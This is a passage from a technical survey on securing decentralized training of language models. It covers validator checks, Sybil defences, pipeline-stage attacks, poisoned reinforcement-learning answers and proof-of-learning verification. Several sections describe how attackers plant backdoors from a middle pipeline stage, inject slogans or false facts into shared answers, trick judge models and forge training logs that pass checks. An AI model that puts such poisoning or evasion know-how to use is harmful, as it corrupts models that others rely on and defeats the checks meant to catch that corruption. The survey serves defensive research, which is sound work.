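| Nodes | Byzantine | Validators per step | Attacks began at step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 1,000 or 5,000 | The model recovered much faster than it would have by training from scratch |
| 64 | 31 | 4 | 1,000 or 5,000 | All attackers banned in 100–150 steps, with the loss back on course after about 150 |

The larger test covered only two attacks, with one run each. Neither language test included "a little is enough", the hardest attack in the image experiments, because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce in every step to carry it out. The error bound that Gorbunov and colleagues cite for centered clipping holds for a Byzantine share of up to 10%, and both tests used a much larger share.

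The overhead was small. Two validators among 16 nodes use an eighth of the computing power, and clipping took less than 4% of each step's time even during an attack. But the nodes were cloud machines with the same type of graphics processor and fast connections. Accusations rely on comparing hashes, so honest nodes must compute gradients that match to the last bit. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which describes a network for training language models, warns that even two identical processors may round differently. On volunteers' mixed hardware, a strict comparison could get honest nodes banned.

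### New identities and second chances

Banning an attacker does little good if it can return under a new name. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many names, which could give it a majority of the votes, validators and slices. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes that false identities also gain weight in the average, since common rules weight participants by their number or by how much data they claim to have.

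Gorbunov and colleagues keep influence roughly proportional to computing power by requiring each new node to compute gradients that the others check but don't use. The node becomes a full member after T successful checks, and the others ban it if it misses or falsifies a single gradient. An attacker with one graphics processor could try to support two identities by picking one at random to compute for at each check. Each identity would then pass a check only half the time, so with T = 10 the expected number of admitted identities is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, compared with 1 for an attacker who supports a single identity honestly.

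An attacker can still rejoin after every ban. In the 16-node example, an honest check comes once every 28 steps on average, so ten checks take about 280 steps of honest work. The attacker can then send another 28 false gradients. It would attack about 9% of the time, or 1/(T + 1) in general. More validators would shorten the honest and attacking phases by the same factor, so only a larger T reduces this share. Gorbunov and colleagues call the admission scheme a heuristic and don't prove convergence for it. The scheme also requires attackers to have somewhat less than half of the total computing power, because Byzantine validators can approve one another without doing the work and use the time they save to support more identities.

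The rule suits rented servers better than home computers. Most of the devices that trained sahajBERT ran only now and then, and a volunteer who closed a laptop during the trial period would have to start again.

Other admission rules charge attackers in different ways:

| Rule | Cost of another identity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation or identity registry | Getting another person or organisation approved | Someone must decide who gets in, and approved members can still cheat |
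| Stake (votes in proportion to a deposit) | No extra cost, but no extra votes either | A rich attacker can buy influence |
| Computing puzzle | A one-off amount of processor time | Cheap if the puzzle is easy |
| Trial period of honest training | A full node's work throughout the trial | Excludes people who take part only occasionally |

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) compared some of these rules in a network where 300 identities, 30% of the total, were false. The members voted on whether to accept new versions of a model. They reached the right answer 84.2% of the time when votes were weighted by each member's record of useful contributions, 62.8% when newcomers had to solve a puzzle, and 47.6% when votes depended on stake. The puzzle took only five seconds of processor time, so an attacker could have solved it for all 300 identities in 25 minutes. A harder puzzle might have done much better.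 The false identities also had no record of useful work, whereas a patient attacker could build one before cheating.

Attackers could also try to choose who checks them. *PoCQ* (2026) prevents this by deriving each node's validators from the previous block of a blockchain, so anyone can reproduce the assignment and no node can influence it. But if that block is public before a node sends its update, the node can work out its validators and cheat only when they are all accomplices. Gorbunov and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the validators after the nodes have committed to their gradients.

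### Large runs that vet their participants

Large language models are too big for nodes to exchange full gradients over the internet at every step. Many recent projects therefore use DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). Each node trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change in its model, called a pseudo-gradient. The nodes average these changes, update the shared model and start the next round from it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that this method also suits contributors who join and leave.

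*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 contributors trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way over 42 days. Up to 14 nodes took part at once, each with eight H100 graphics processors. Nodes trained alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, between exchanges. The safeguards dealt with crashes. Nodes that sent no heartbeat signal for six seconds were removed from the group, and if a node failed during an exchange, the others retried without it.

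INTELLECT-1 relied on its nodes being honest. The nodes took a plain average of their values, so any one of them could have set the result to anything. They compressed each value to eight bits and cut off extremes, but the cut-off depended on the spread of the values in the same message, so a node that multiplied all its values by 1,000 would have raised the limit by the same factor. They also used a ring all-reduce, in which each node adds its own values to a running total and passes the total on. No node sees the separate contributions, so none could have compared them, as a robust aggregation rule requires. Butterfly all-reduce avoids this problem because one node receives every node's version of a given slice of the values.

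Psyche, a training network from the company Nous Research, also began with approved participants. According to *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, the company would screen computing providers at first and open the network later. It planned to have several nodes repeat the same work and to compare the results within a tolerance, but called practical verification an open problem. *The Next Phase of Psyche* reports that the network's first large run, a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience, showed that training over the internet works at this scale. The run therefore did not test whether the network could survive an attack.

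*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) classifies both INTELLECT-1 and Consilience as runs with whitelisted participants. Its own run was open to anyone, but each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 graphics processors, far more than a typical volunteer owns. The resulting 72-billion-parameter model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in a data centre. A validator tested whether updates improved the model, rather than recomputing gradients, and chose which ones to include. Participants earned rewards for useful work. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) was also open to anyone, but it used reinforcement learning.

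Vetting establishes who runs a node, but an approved organisation may still have poisoned data or a hacked machine. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies organisations that adapt a language model together by exchanging small add-on modules with their neighbours. One poisoned node made its neighbours' models refuse 48–63% of prompts containing a secret trigger, even though those neighbours had not trained on any poisoned examples. A defence called CHORUS, in which nodes check modules before merging them, cut that rate to at most 2.2%.

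### What infrequent and compressed exchange changes

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) shows that an honest update computed over several local steps behaves roughly like an average of several gradients, so it contains less noise that could hide an attack. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that honest models drift further apart as the number of steps between exchanges grows. More local steps may therefore help robust aggregation at first and then make false updates harder to recognise.

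Random checks also catch attackers later in training and take more computation. INTELLECT-1 had only about 930 exchanges. If four of its 14 nodes had been Byzantine and one validator had checked one node per exchange, each attacker would have sent about 20 false updates before being banned. That is 2% of all exchanges, compared with 0.1% for the 28 false gradients in the image experiments. For each check, the validator would have had to repeat 38 minutes of work on eight H100s, and every node would have had to do the same after an accusation.

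Compression also makes robust aggregation harder. In Covenant-72B, each node sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values. If 20 nodes chose their values independently, each parameter would receive only 0.3 values on average. A coordinate-wise median would then return zero almost everywhere, and an attacker could concentrate on parameters that few honest nodes had chosen. Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to their median length, which stops an oversized update from dominating. But this scaling would not change a reversed update of normal length, so the run depended on the validator to reject it.

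Two recent methods make compressed updates easier to compare, although both use a central server. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), the server picks the same random set of parameters for every node, so all nodes send values for the same parameters. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) lets nodes send their largest changes instead. These changes update a running estimate of each node's full vector, and the server applies its robust rule to the estimates. Without a server, volunteers could use their joint random draw to choose the shared set of parameters.

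Updates are also harder to check when nodes save the values they didn't send and add them to later updates, as they did in Covenant-72B. Each node kept 95% of this remainder per round, so a value it held back could still have 60% of its original weight ten rounds later. A validator with only the current model and the assigned data couldn't reproduce the node's update. It would also need the saved remainder, which has as many values as the model, and proof that the node hadn't altered it.

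## When strangers hold parts of the model or generate its training data

In data-parallel training, all nodes compute the same kind of vector, so a node can clip outliers or take a median of the vectors it receives. These defenses don't apply to two newer ways of dividing the work, because the nodes don't produce comparable vectors to average. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next node. In decentralized reinforcement learning, some nodes generate answers to questions and others train on those answers.

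### How one stage corrupts the others

Pipeline parallelism lets a group train a model too large for any member's machine by splitting it into stages of a few layers each. In the forward pass, each stage sends its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute from a batch, to the next stage. In the backward pass, each stage receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its activations, uses it to update its layers, and sends the previous stage the gradient with respect to that stage's activations. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes pipeline training over slow connections as well established, now that nodes can compress what they send.

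Suppose three stages each multiply their input by a single weight, and the weights are 2, 3 and 1. An input of 1 becomes 2, then 6, and the output is 6. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradients for the three weights are 3, 2 and 6. Suppose the middle stage then sends −6 instead of 6 but handles the backward pass correctly. The error changes from 1 to −11, and the gradients at the first and third stages become −33 and 66. Both honest stages have calculated correctly, yet the first moves its weight in the wrong direction and the third moves its weight eleven times as far as it should.

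A dishonest node also affects more of the training than it would if every node held a full copy of the model. If 128 nodes with full copies average their gradients equally, each contributes 1/128 of the result. If the same nodes form eight pipelines of 16 stages, each node handles an eighth of all samples, and its errors can reach every layer. With a single pipeline, every sample passes through every node.

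In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several language models in a six-stage pipeline while an attacker took over one stage in a fixed share of the training steps. The attacker either reversed the sign of the activations or replaced the gradients with random noise. The researchers measured perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts text. When the attacker interfered in 70% of the steps, the perplexity of a 350-million-parameter model on web text rose from 41 to about 3,580 with either method. With attacks in 30% of the steps, the results were erratic, and some attacked models beat the clean ones. The researchers suspect overfitting, because they had switched off dropout, a standard protection against it.

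### Recomputing a neighbour's stage

A node can't tell whether the activations it receives are false, because it has nothing to compare them with. Lu and colleagues therefore have each node repeat its predecessor's work:

1. Each node keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers as well as its own.
2. Each stage sends the next one both its input and its output. The receiver runs the copied layers on that input and checks that the output matches.
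3. Each stage also sends its output directly to the node two places further on, so the stage in between can't lie about what it received.

After an alarm, a trusted central server narrows the suspects to two neighbouring stages by relaying the messages. Training can then continue with the data skipping both stages.

When half of the steps were attacked, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 37 on web text with this defence and 2,435 without it, compared with 53 when there was no attack. Skipping layers probably reduced overfitting, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a well-tuned model would lose with the defence.

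*Position*, the version published in 2024, calls this a "100% detection strategy". That holds if only one stage misbehaves at a time, as the paper's threat model assumes. If stages 3 and 4 collude, stage 3 can send a false output, and stage 4 can process it correctly without raising an alarm. The false values then pass both of stage 5's checks, because stage 4's output is correct for its input and that input matches what stage 3 sent stage 5 directly.

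### Comparing signals with a running average

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeating the work by placing trusted verifier nodes between the stages and routing all activations and gradients through them. Several pipelines run side by side, so each stage has several nodes working on different batches. For each stage, a verifier keeps one running average of the nodes' activations and another of their gradients. At each step, the activation average retains 90% of its old value and the gradient average retains 80%. The verifier uses four distance measures to compare each new message with the matching average, including the mean absolute difference and the share of values whose sign differs. A message fails if any of these distances is far outside its usual range. A node is banned after five failures, or immediately after an extreme one, but a long run of normal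 messages cancels earlier failures.

An honest node that receives false activations will also produce strange outputs. A verifier that flags a message therefore warns the verifiers further along not to blame the nodes they check. The affected nodes receive the stored average gradient instead of a real one, so they can keep working.

The main tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and 128 nodes in eight pipelines. A quarter of the nodes at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious nodes attacked at the same time. Without an attack, the final loss on unseen text was 3.82.

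| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Loss without the check | Loss with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations with reversed signs | 100% | 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients replaced by noise of a normal size | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
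| Gradients with reversed signs | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped at random | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

A model that guesses uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76. The check stopped the attacks that ruined training, but it missed small manipulations of gradients. One likely reason is that honest gradients change sign from batch to batch, so their average is close to zero and a reversed gradient is about as far from it as the original. These misses are consistent with the researchers' theorem, which guarantees only that undetected attackers shift the solution by an amount proportional to the detection threshold.

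Results were less consistent with larger models. In a model with 4 billion parameters, under a mixture of attacks on activations, the check caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught every node that sent old activations, but more than 60% of the nodes it flagged were honest.

The method also depends on strong assumptions. The verifiers and the first and last stages must be honest, and so must every node during a warm-up period, which lasted for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the organiser to run the verifiers, which need no graphics processors and cost about an eighth as much to rent as a training node. The pipeline therefore again needs a trusted party at every link.

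More than half of the nodes at each stage must also be honest. The experiments fixed the number of malicious nodes at two or three of the eight in each stage, but random assignment would spread them less evenly. If 32 of 128 nodes were malicious and the organiser assigned all the nodes at random, an average of 1.7 of the 16 stages would have at least four malicious nodes out of eight. With a 5% risk of failure, the paper's formula for safe random assignment allows 19 malicious nodes in a 16-by-16 grid and gives no guarantee for eight pipelines of 16 stages.

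Duplicating all the work would remove most of these assumptions. In a comparison by Dolatabadi and colleagues, full duplication catches every attacker but halves the speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. Their own check caught 87% of the attackers in a mixed attack, and about one in twelve of the nodes it flagged was honest.

### A backdoor from a middle stage

Attacks that disrupt training show up in the loss, but Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that an attacker holding a single middle stage can also plant a backdoor that barely affects the loss. The attacker sees only activations and gradients, not the prompts or the model's answers. But because the group is fine-tuning an openly available model, the attacker can work out a harmful change to its own layers in advance and blend it in gradually during the joint training.

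Researchers divided a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages, gave an attacker control of the second, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. When a harmful request contained the attacker's trigger word, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests, although the same training erased a version that the attacker had inserted all at once.

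The experiment covers one small model, and the attacker knew which layers it would hold. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defences, and Dolatabadi and colleagues exclude backdoors from the scope of their check. A running average may adapt to a gradual change instead of flagging it. Recomputing the stage should work better, because the outputs of a checker that updates its copy honestly would soon differ from those of the attacker's altered layers. If several nodes train copies of the same stage, they can also apply a robust rule when they average their parameter gradients. The Llama experiment had only one node per stage, so it had no other copies to compare.

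### Learning from strangers' answers

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it answer questions and rewarding good answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, collects several answers to each question and scores them, often with an automatic test that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answer i then gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ,

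where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the others less likely.

This suits slow connections because nodes can exchange text instead of gradients. In the experiments below, a training step used 384 answers of at most 1,024 tokens each. At four bytes per token, that is at most about 1.6 megabytes, while a full gradient for the 1.5-billion-parameter model would be 6 gigabytes.

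The weakness is that a single reward covers the entire answer. A correct solution to a maths problem that also contains an irrelevant slogan still earns the full reward, so the model learns the slogan along with the maths. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested this with four models that shared their answers, one of them malicious. It measured how often the honest models learned the unwanted behaviour within 100 steps, and repeated the attacks with two defences.

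| What the attacker taught | Effect on honest models | With a token-probability check | With a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers | Prevented | Prevented |
| Use of the attacker's code library | In over 50% of programs | Prevented | Prevented |
| A false sum (2 + 2 = 5) | In about 90% of answers | Not prevented | Learned at first, then unlearned |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not prevented | Not prevented |

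The attacker's influence depends on how the nodes divide the questions. In the "horizontal" arrangement, all nodes answer the same questions, so an attacker's answers are compared with honest ones. In the "vertical" arrangement, each node chooses its own questions and supplies all the answers to them, so an attacker also controls what its answers are compared with. When the malicious share was very low, horizontal attacks failed, but vertical attacks lost little strength. The false-sum attack works only in the vertical arrangement, because the attacker has to pick questions in which the sum naturally comes up.

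Withholding the correct answers from the nodes didn't help against the two attacks that Blagoev and colleagues tested this way, since an attacker can often work out the answers using the model itself.

### Filtering poisoned answers

Discarding answers with unusual rewards, by analogy with robust aggregation, would be counterproductive. Early in training, one correct answer among many failures is an outlier, but it is also the answer the model most needs to learn from.

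The token-probability check requires all nodes to have the same model. Each node runs a received answer through its own copy and rejects it if any token is outside the 50 most likely at that point. The check catches a slogan in the middle of a calculation but can miss a wrong digit after "2 + 2 =", because digits are plausible there. It also misses needlessly long answers, since the attacker generates them with the same model.

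Nodes with different models can use a separate judge model, which reads each answer and sets the reward to zero if it finds something false or irrelevant. The judge in the experiments had 14 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the models in training. In a separate test with the slogan and the false sum, it accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned answers but also rejected a quarter of the good honest answers. A larger judge was not always better, as one with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of honest answers but also 37% of those containing the slogan. When the models in training judged the answers themselves, they ended up accepting everything, because they received no reward for spotting an attack.

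Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the defences, for example by adding text that tricks the judge. Long answers need a length limit suited to the task. If all nodes used the same model, published their random seeds and got bit-for-bit identical results, others could reproduce each answer and reject any that differed.

### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* describes a two-week project by the company Prime Intellect that used strangers' answers to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute, but only to one part of the process:

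1. Contributors download the current model and generate answers to maths and programming questions.
2. Trusted validators check the answers. If a file fails, they reject it, and the contributor is fined and loses its place.
3. A trusted cluster trains the model on the accepted answers and sends out the new version through trusted relay servers.

Generating answers took about four times as much computation as training on them, so outsiders did most of the computation without changing the model's parameters. Sending the 62-gigabyte model to everyone took 14 minutes on average. To avoid waiting, contributors used a version at least two steps old. In tests on a smaller model, a delay of up to four steps did not slow learning.

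A formula assigns questions to contributors, who can't choose their own. It uses the contributor's address, the training step and the number of files already submitted, and validators can repeat the calculation. This should make the false-sum attack much harder, because the attacker would have to wait for suitable questions.

Each answer comes with a TOPLOC proof, a compact record of the model's internal states that shows whether the contributor used the right model. A contributor could also produce a valid record by running text from another source through the right model. Validators therefore also check the token probabilities, since a model usually gives very low probabilities to some tokens in text it didn't write. This test might detect a slogan repeated in many answers, but probably not one wrong digit in an answer of thousands of tokens.

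The reward gives some protection against needlessly long answers. Each question states a target length, and the reward falls by 0.0003 for every token above or below it, so an answer that is 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3 of a possible 1. However, contributors report their own rewards, and the validators' listed check only requires these to be within set bounds, so a contributor could report a reward of 1 for a wrong answer and pass that check.

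The finished model scored slightly higher than its starting point, QwQ-32B, on maths and programming, but about two points lower on following instructions. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, it scored 78.8%, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B. These results show that the system can train a model with outside help, but the researchers did not report testing it against poisoned answers. The successor, INTELLECT-3, adds no evidence on this point because Prime Intellect says it trained that model on 512 graphics processors in 64 interconnected machines that it managed itself.

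### What attackers can touch and defenders can recompute

| | Middle stage of a pipeline | Contributor of answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Its own layers, and the activations and gradients that reach it | The whole model, the questions and often the correct answers |
| What it can change | Every sample that passes through it, and its own layers | Only the text and scores it submits |
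| What a defender can recompute | The stage's output, given its input and a current copy of its layers | The model's internal states and the probability of every token |
| Cost of a full check | About as much as the original work | As little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the answer |

A validator can check generated text faster than a model can generate it. The model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The validator already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens at once. But checking a pipeline stage's output takes as much computation as producing it.

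Validators also have time to check an answer, since it can wait in a queue until they approve it. But a false activation spreads to the next stage within the same training step. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks can damage a pipeline within a few steps, so occasional random checks may come too late. Clipping allowed Gorbunov and colleagues to rely on rare checks, but clipping a gradient average does not stop false activations from reaching the next stage.

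## Proving that training was done as claimed

When a node trains alone for hours and then returns a model, the other nodes can't tell from the model alone whether it did all the work, skipped part of it or used different data. Repeating the training would settle this but double the computation. Since 2021, researchers have looked for evidence that takes less computation to check.

### A log that others can re-run

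Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that trainers keep a log of the run. An owner could use the log to show that it had trained a stolen model, and a client could use it to check the workers it had hired. The log contains a copy of the model (a checkpoint) saved every k steps, the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the step length.

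The verifier first tests whether the starting parameters look random, because a thief could otherwise start from the finished model. It then measures how far the model moved between neighbouring checkpoints and re-runs the Q largest moves in each epoch, meaning each pass through the data. If W′ is the verifier's result and W the checkpoint in the log, the segment passes when

d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because honest steps are usually small, while a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints has to make a big jump somewhere.

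The tolerance is needed because computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of threads, and different types of processor split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that three types of Nvidia processor trained different models even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings.

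These differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured them as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated a single step of training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.001. When they repeated the whole run, it was about 0.95, almost as large as between unrelated models. The verifier therefore has to restart from a logged checkpoint for each segment.

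### What checking costs and catches

The runs in these experiments had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, re-running one segment per epoch takes 20,000 steps, about 26% of the original work. A checkpoint every ten steps cuts this to 2.6%, but the trainer then has to store 7,800 checkpoints. For ResNet-50, whose checkpoints are 92 megabytes each, that takes about 718 gigabytes.

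The verifier can also pick segments at random. Suppose it re-runs 20 of the 780 segments in the first version of the log, and any false segment among them fails the check.

| False segments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 8 (about 1%) | 19% |
| 78 (10%) | 88% |
| 390 (half) | Over 99.999% |

Random checks work well against a trainer who skips much of the work to save money, but they are likely to miss an attacker who needs only a few false steps to do damage.

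### Forged logs

The table assumes that false segments fail when the verifier re-runs them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to make them pass. Their forger has the finished model and works backwards:

1. It draws random starting parameters from the required distribution and rearranges them, putting the largest value where the finished model has its largest, and so on. The result looks random but is unusually close to the finished model.
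2. It places fake checkpoints between the two models, each within δ of the next.
3. It alters the training images slightly until their gradients are almost zero.

When the verifier trains on these images, the model barely moves, so it is still within δ of the next checkpoint. The changes to the images are invisible to the eye. Each fake step takes about 31 gradient computations, so a forged log of 2,000 steps takes about 62,000, compared with 78,000 for honest training.

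Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack needed a large tolerance and a long checkpoint interval. On CIFAR-100, it stopped working when they made both ten times smaller. But they also found an attack that works with any fixed tolerance and takes almost no computation. The forger places checkpoints along a straight line to the finished model and claims to have used a tiny step length.

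Suppose a model has one parameter, which the forger wants to move from 0 to 1, and the tolerance δ is 0.01. The forger logs 200 moves of 0.005 each. When the verifier re-runs the move that starts at 0.5, the tiny step length leaves the parameter at 0.5, while the log gives 0.505, which is within the tolerance. All 200 moves pass this way, so checking every segment doesn't expose the forgery.

Another of their attacks exploits the rule of checking only the largest moves. In each epoch, the forger trains honestly for Q segments with a large step length and fills in the rest with small fake moves. In tests with Q = 5, the verifier always selected the honest segments. Choosing segments at random would prevent this attack, but not the one with tiny steps.

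Because the straight line can end at any model, an outsourced trainer could also plant a backdoor using poisoned data and then forge a log that lists only clean data.

### Why nobody can set the tolerance safely

Fang and colleagues prove that each training step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a given share of honest results, such as 99%. To calculate it, the verifier would need to know how rounding noise is distributed at that step. The noise depends on the hardware, the software and the current state of the model, and no existing theory predicts it. A fixed tolerance has to allow for the noisiest steps, which leaves room for forgery at all the others. In the experiments the tolerance δ was 0.008, large enough that 125 moves of that size cover the distance between two independently trained models.

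Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the length of the move. In the example, the logged move is 0.005 and the verifier's is almost zero, so the forged log fails if the difference has to be smaller than the shorter move. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but the researchers could not prove that it would stop new ones. More generally, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces all the parameters to one number, so several different checkpoints can pass the same test.

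Even with a tighter tolerance, someone who knows the finished model might be able to construct a log in which every step is valid, using little computation. Fang and colleagues conclude that proving the security of proof-of-learning requires a better understanding of how deep learning converges.

### Taking choices away from the trainer

The forgers in these attacks choose their own data or step length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails if the verifier already knows the dataset. Later methods therefore fix more of the training run in advance.

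*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes proof-of-training-data, in which the trainer commits to a random seed that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. The verifier then looks for traces of that data in the checkpoints. A model temporarily fits recently seen examples better than others, so its loss on them should drop sharply at the next checkpoint. The researchers found this effect in GPT-2 and in models with up to a billion parameters.

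The verifier can also use the size of the effect to estimate the most data the trainer could have skipped. It measures how much the model's fit to each of the segment's examples improved over the segment, and does the same for examples outside the training data. Suppose 10% of the outside examples improved by less than some threshold. If the trainer had skipped the whole segment, about 10% of the segment's examples should fall below that threshold too. If only 2% do, the trainer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them.

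These tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run, and the verifier re-runs only suspicious segments. But the tests are heuristics without a security proof, and the verifier must see the data and the model. Choi and colleagues say that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss changes to a few examples. This is a serious gap because an attacker may need only a few examples to plant a backdoor.

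Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, aim only to make cheating unprofitable. The protocol assigns the random seed, the trainer publishes hashes of its checkpoints, and the verifier re-runs a few randomly chosen segments. Suppose a job has ten segments, costs 100 to do and pays 150, and the verifier checks one segment. An honest trainer earns 50. A trainer that fakes one segment spends 90 but has a 10% chance of losing the payment, so it earns 45 on average.

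This argument covers trainers who want money. A Byzantine node that wants to damage the model may not care about the payment, and its one false segment has a 90% chance of escaping the check. Verifiers also have a reason to approve everything without checking if nobody cheats, because it saves them work. Zhao and colleagues address this by having trainers include harmless deviations, which earn verifiers a bonus when found. They estimate that checking takes at most a tenth as much computation as training. However, the protocol expects honest re-runs to match, and for machines that round differently they suggest high precision and a small tolerance. Setting the tolerance therefore remains a problem unless the machines can produce identical results.

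### Making different machines agree exactly

Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance by training at a higher precision than the model needs and rounding after each operation. Rounding hides most hardware differences, but not when two processors' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When rounding to one decimal place, a processor that computes 0.2499 gets 0.2, while one that computes 0.2501 gets 0.3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and an auditor re-running the job copies those choices.

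With this method, three types of Nvidia processor produced identical results for ResNet-50 and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. The auditor and trainer can then compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, the auditor and trainer use binary search to find the first step on which they disagree, which takes at most 17 comparisons for 78,000 steps. A judge can settle the dispute by re-running that step. The client still has to find an auditor who can repeat the entire run and whom it trusts to report any discrepancy.

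Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, narrow the dispute further, to a single operation such as one matrix multiplication. The client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power proceeds as follows:

1. Each provider sends the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. The providers re-run the stretch just before it and send hashes of 20 checkpoints from within that stretch. They repeat this until a single step remains, which takes four rounds for 78,000 steps.
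3. For that step, each provider sends hashes that cover the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation whose records differ.
4. If the providers disagree about the operation's result, the referee recomputes it. If they disagree about its inputs or its place in the model, the referee can check the earlier records instead.

With 20 checkpoints per round, each provider repeats less than 6% of the run. The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest, even if all the others collude. If all the providers return the same wrong result, there is no dispute to expose the error. Providers that rent machines from the same data centre could also share a fault.

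Verde requires identical results from different processors, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that always performs additions in the same order. This limits how much work a processor can do in parallel. With RepOps, training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Since two providers each run the training, a checked run on A100s takes about 3.3 times the processor time of an unchecked one.

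The rounding log slows training less, by 20–40% for GPT-2, but Arun and colleagues say it takes up 18 megabytes per step, or 1.4 terabytes for 78,000 steps. They add that hardware errors may extend beyond the extra digits. RepOps avoids both problems, but the 2025 version supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single graphics processor, while large language models usually train at lower precision on many processors.

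### Fingerprints of generated text

Checking generated text is easier than checking training because errors don't build up over thousands of steps. *TOPLOC* (2025), the method that INTELLECT-2 used to check contributors' answers, records the 128 largest values in the model's final internal state once every 32 tokens and stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for small differences caused by hardware.

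For Llama-3.1-8B, storing the whole internal state would take 8,192 bytes per token, while TOPLOC's fingerprint takes eight bytes per token at two bytes per coefficient. The validator has to be honest and needs the same model as the contributor. TOPLOC relies on a tolerance, so a very small change to the model might go undetected. The method also cannot show that someone computed a gradient or trained a model correctly.

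### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation is correct without revealing the model or data, and without anyone repeating the work. The trainer commits to its numbers, expresses each operation as equations in whole-number arithmetic, and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the result were false. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, so hardware rounding is no longer a problem.

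The obstacle is how long the proofs take to compute. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long, often random, and carries its state from step to step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. At 15 minutes per step, proving 78,000 steps would take more than two years.

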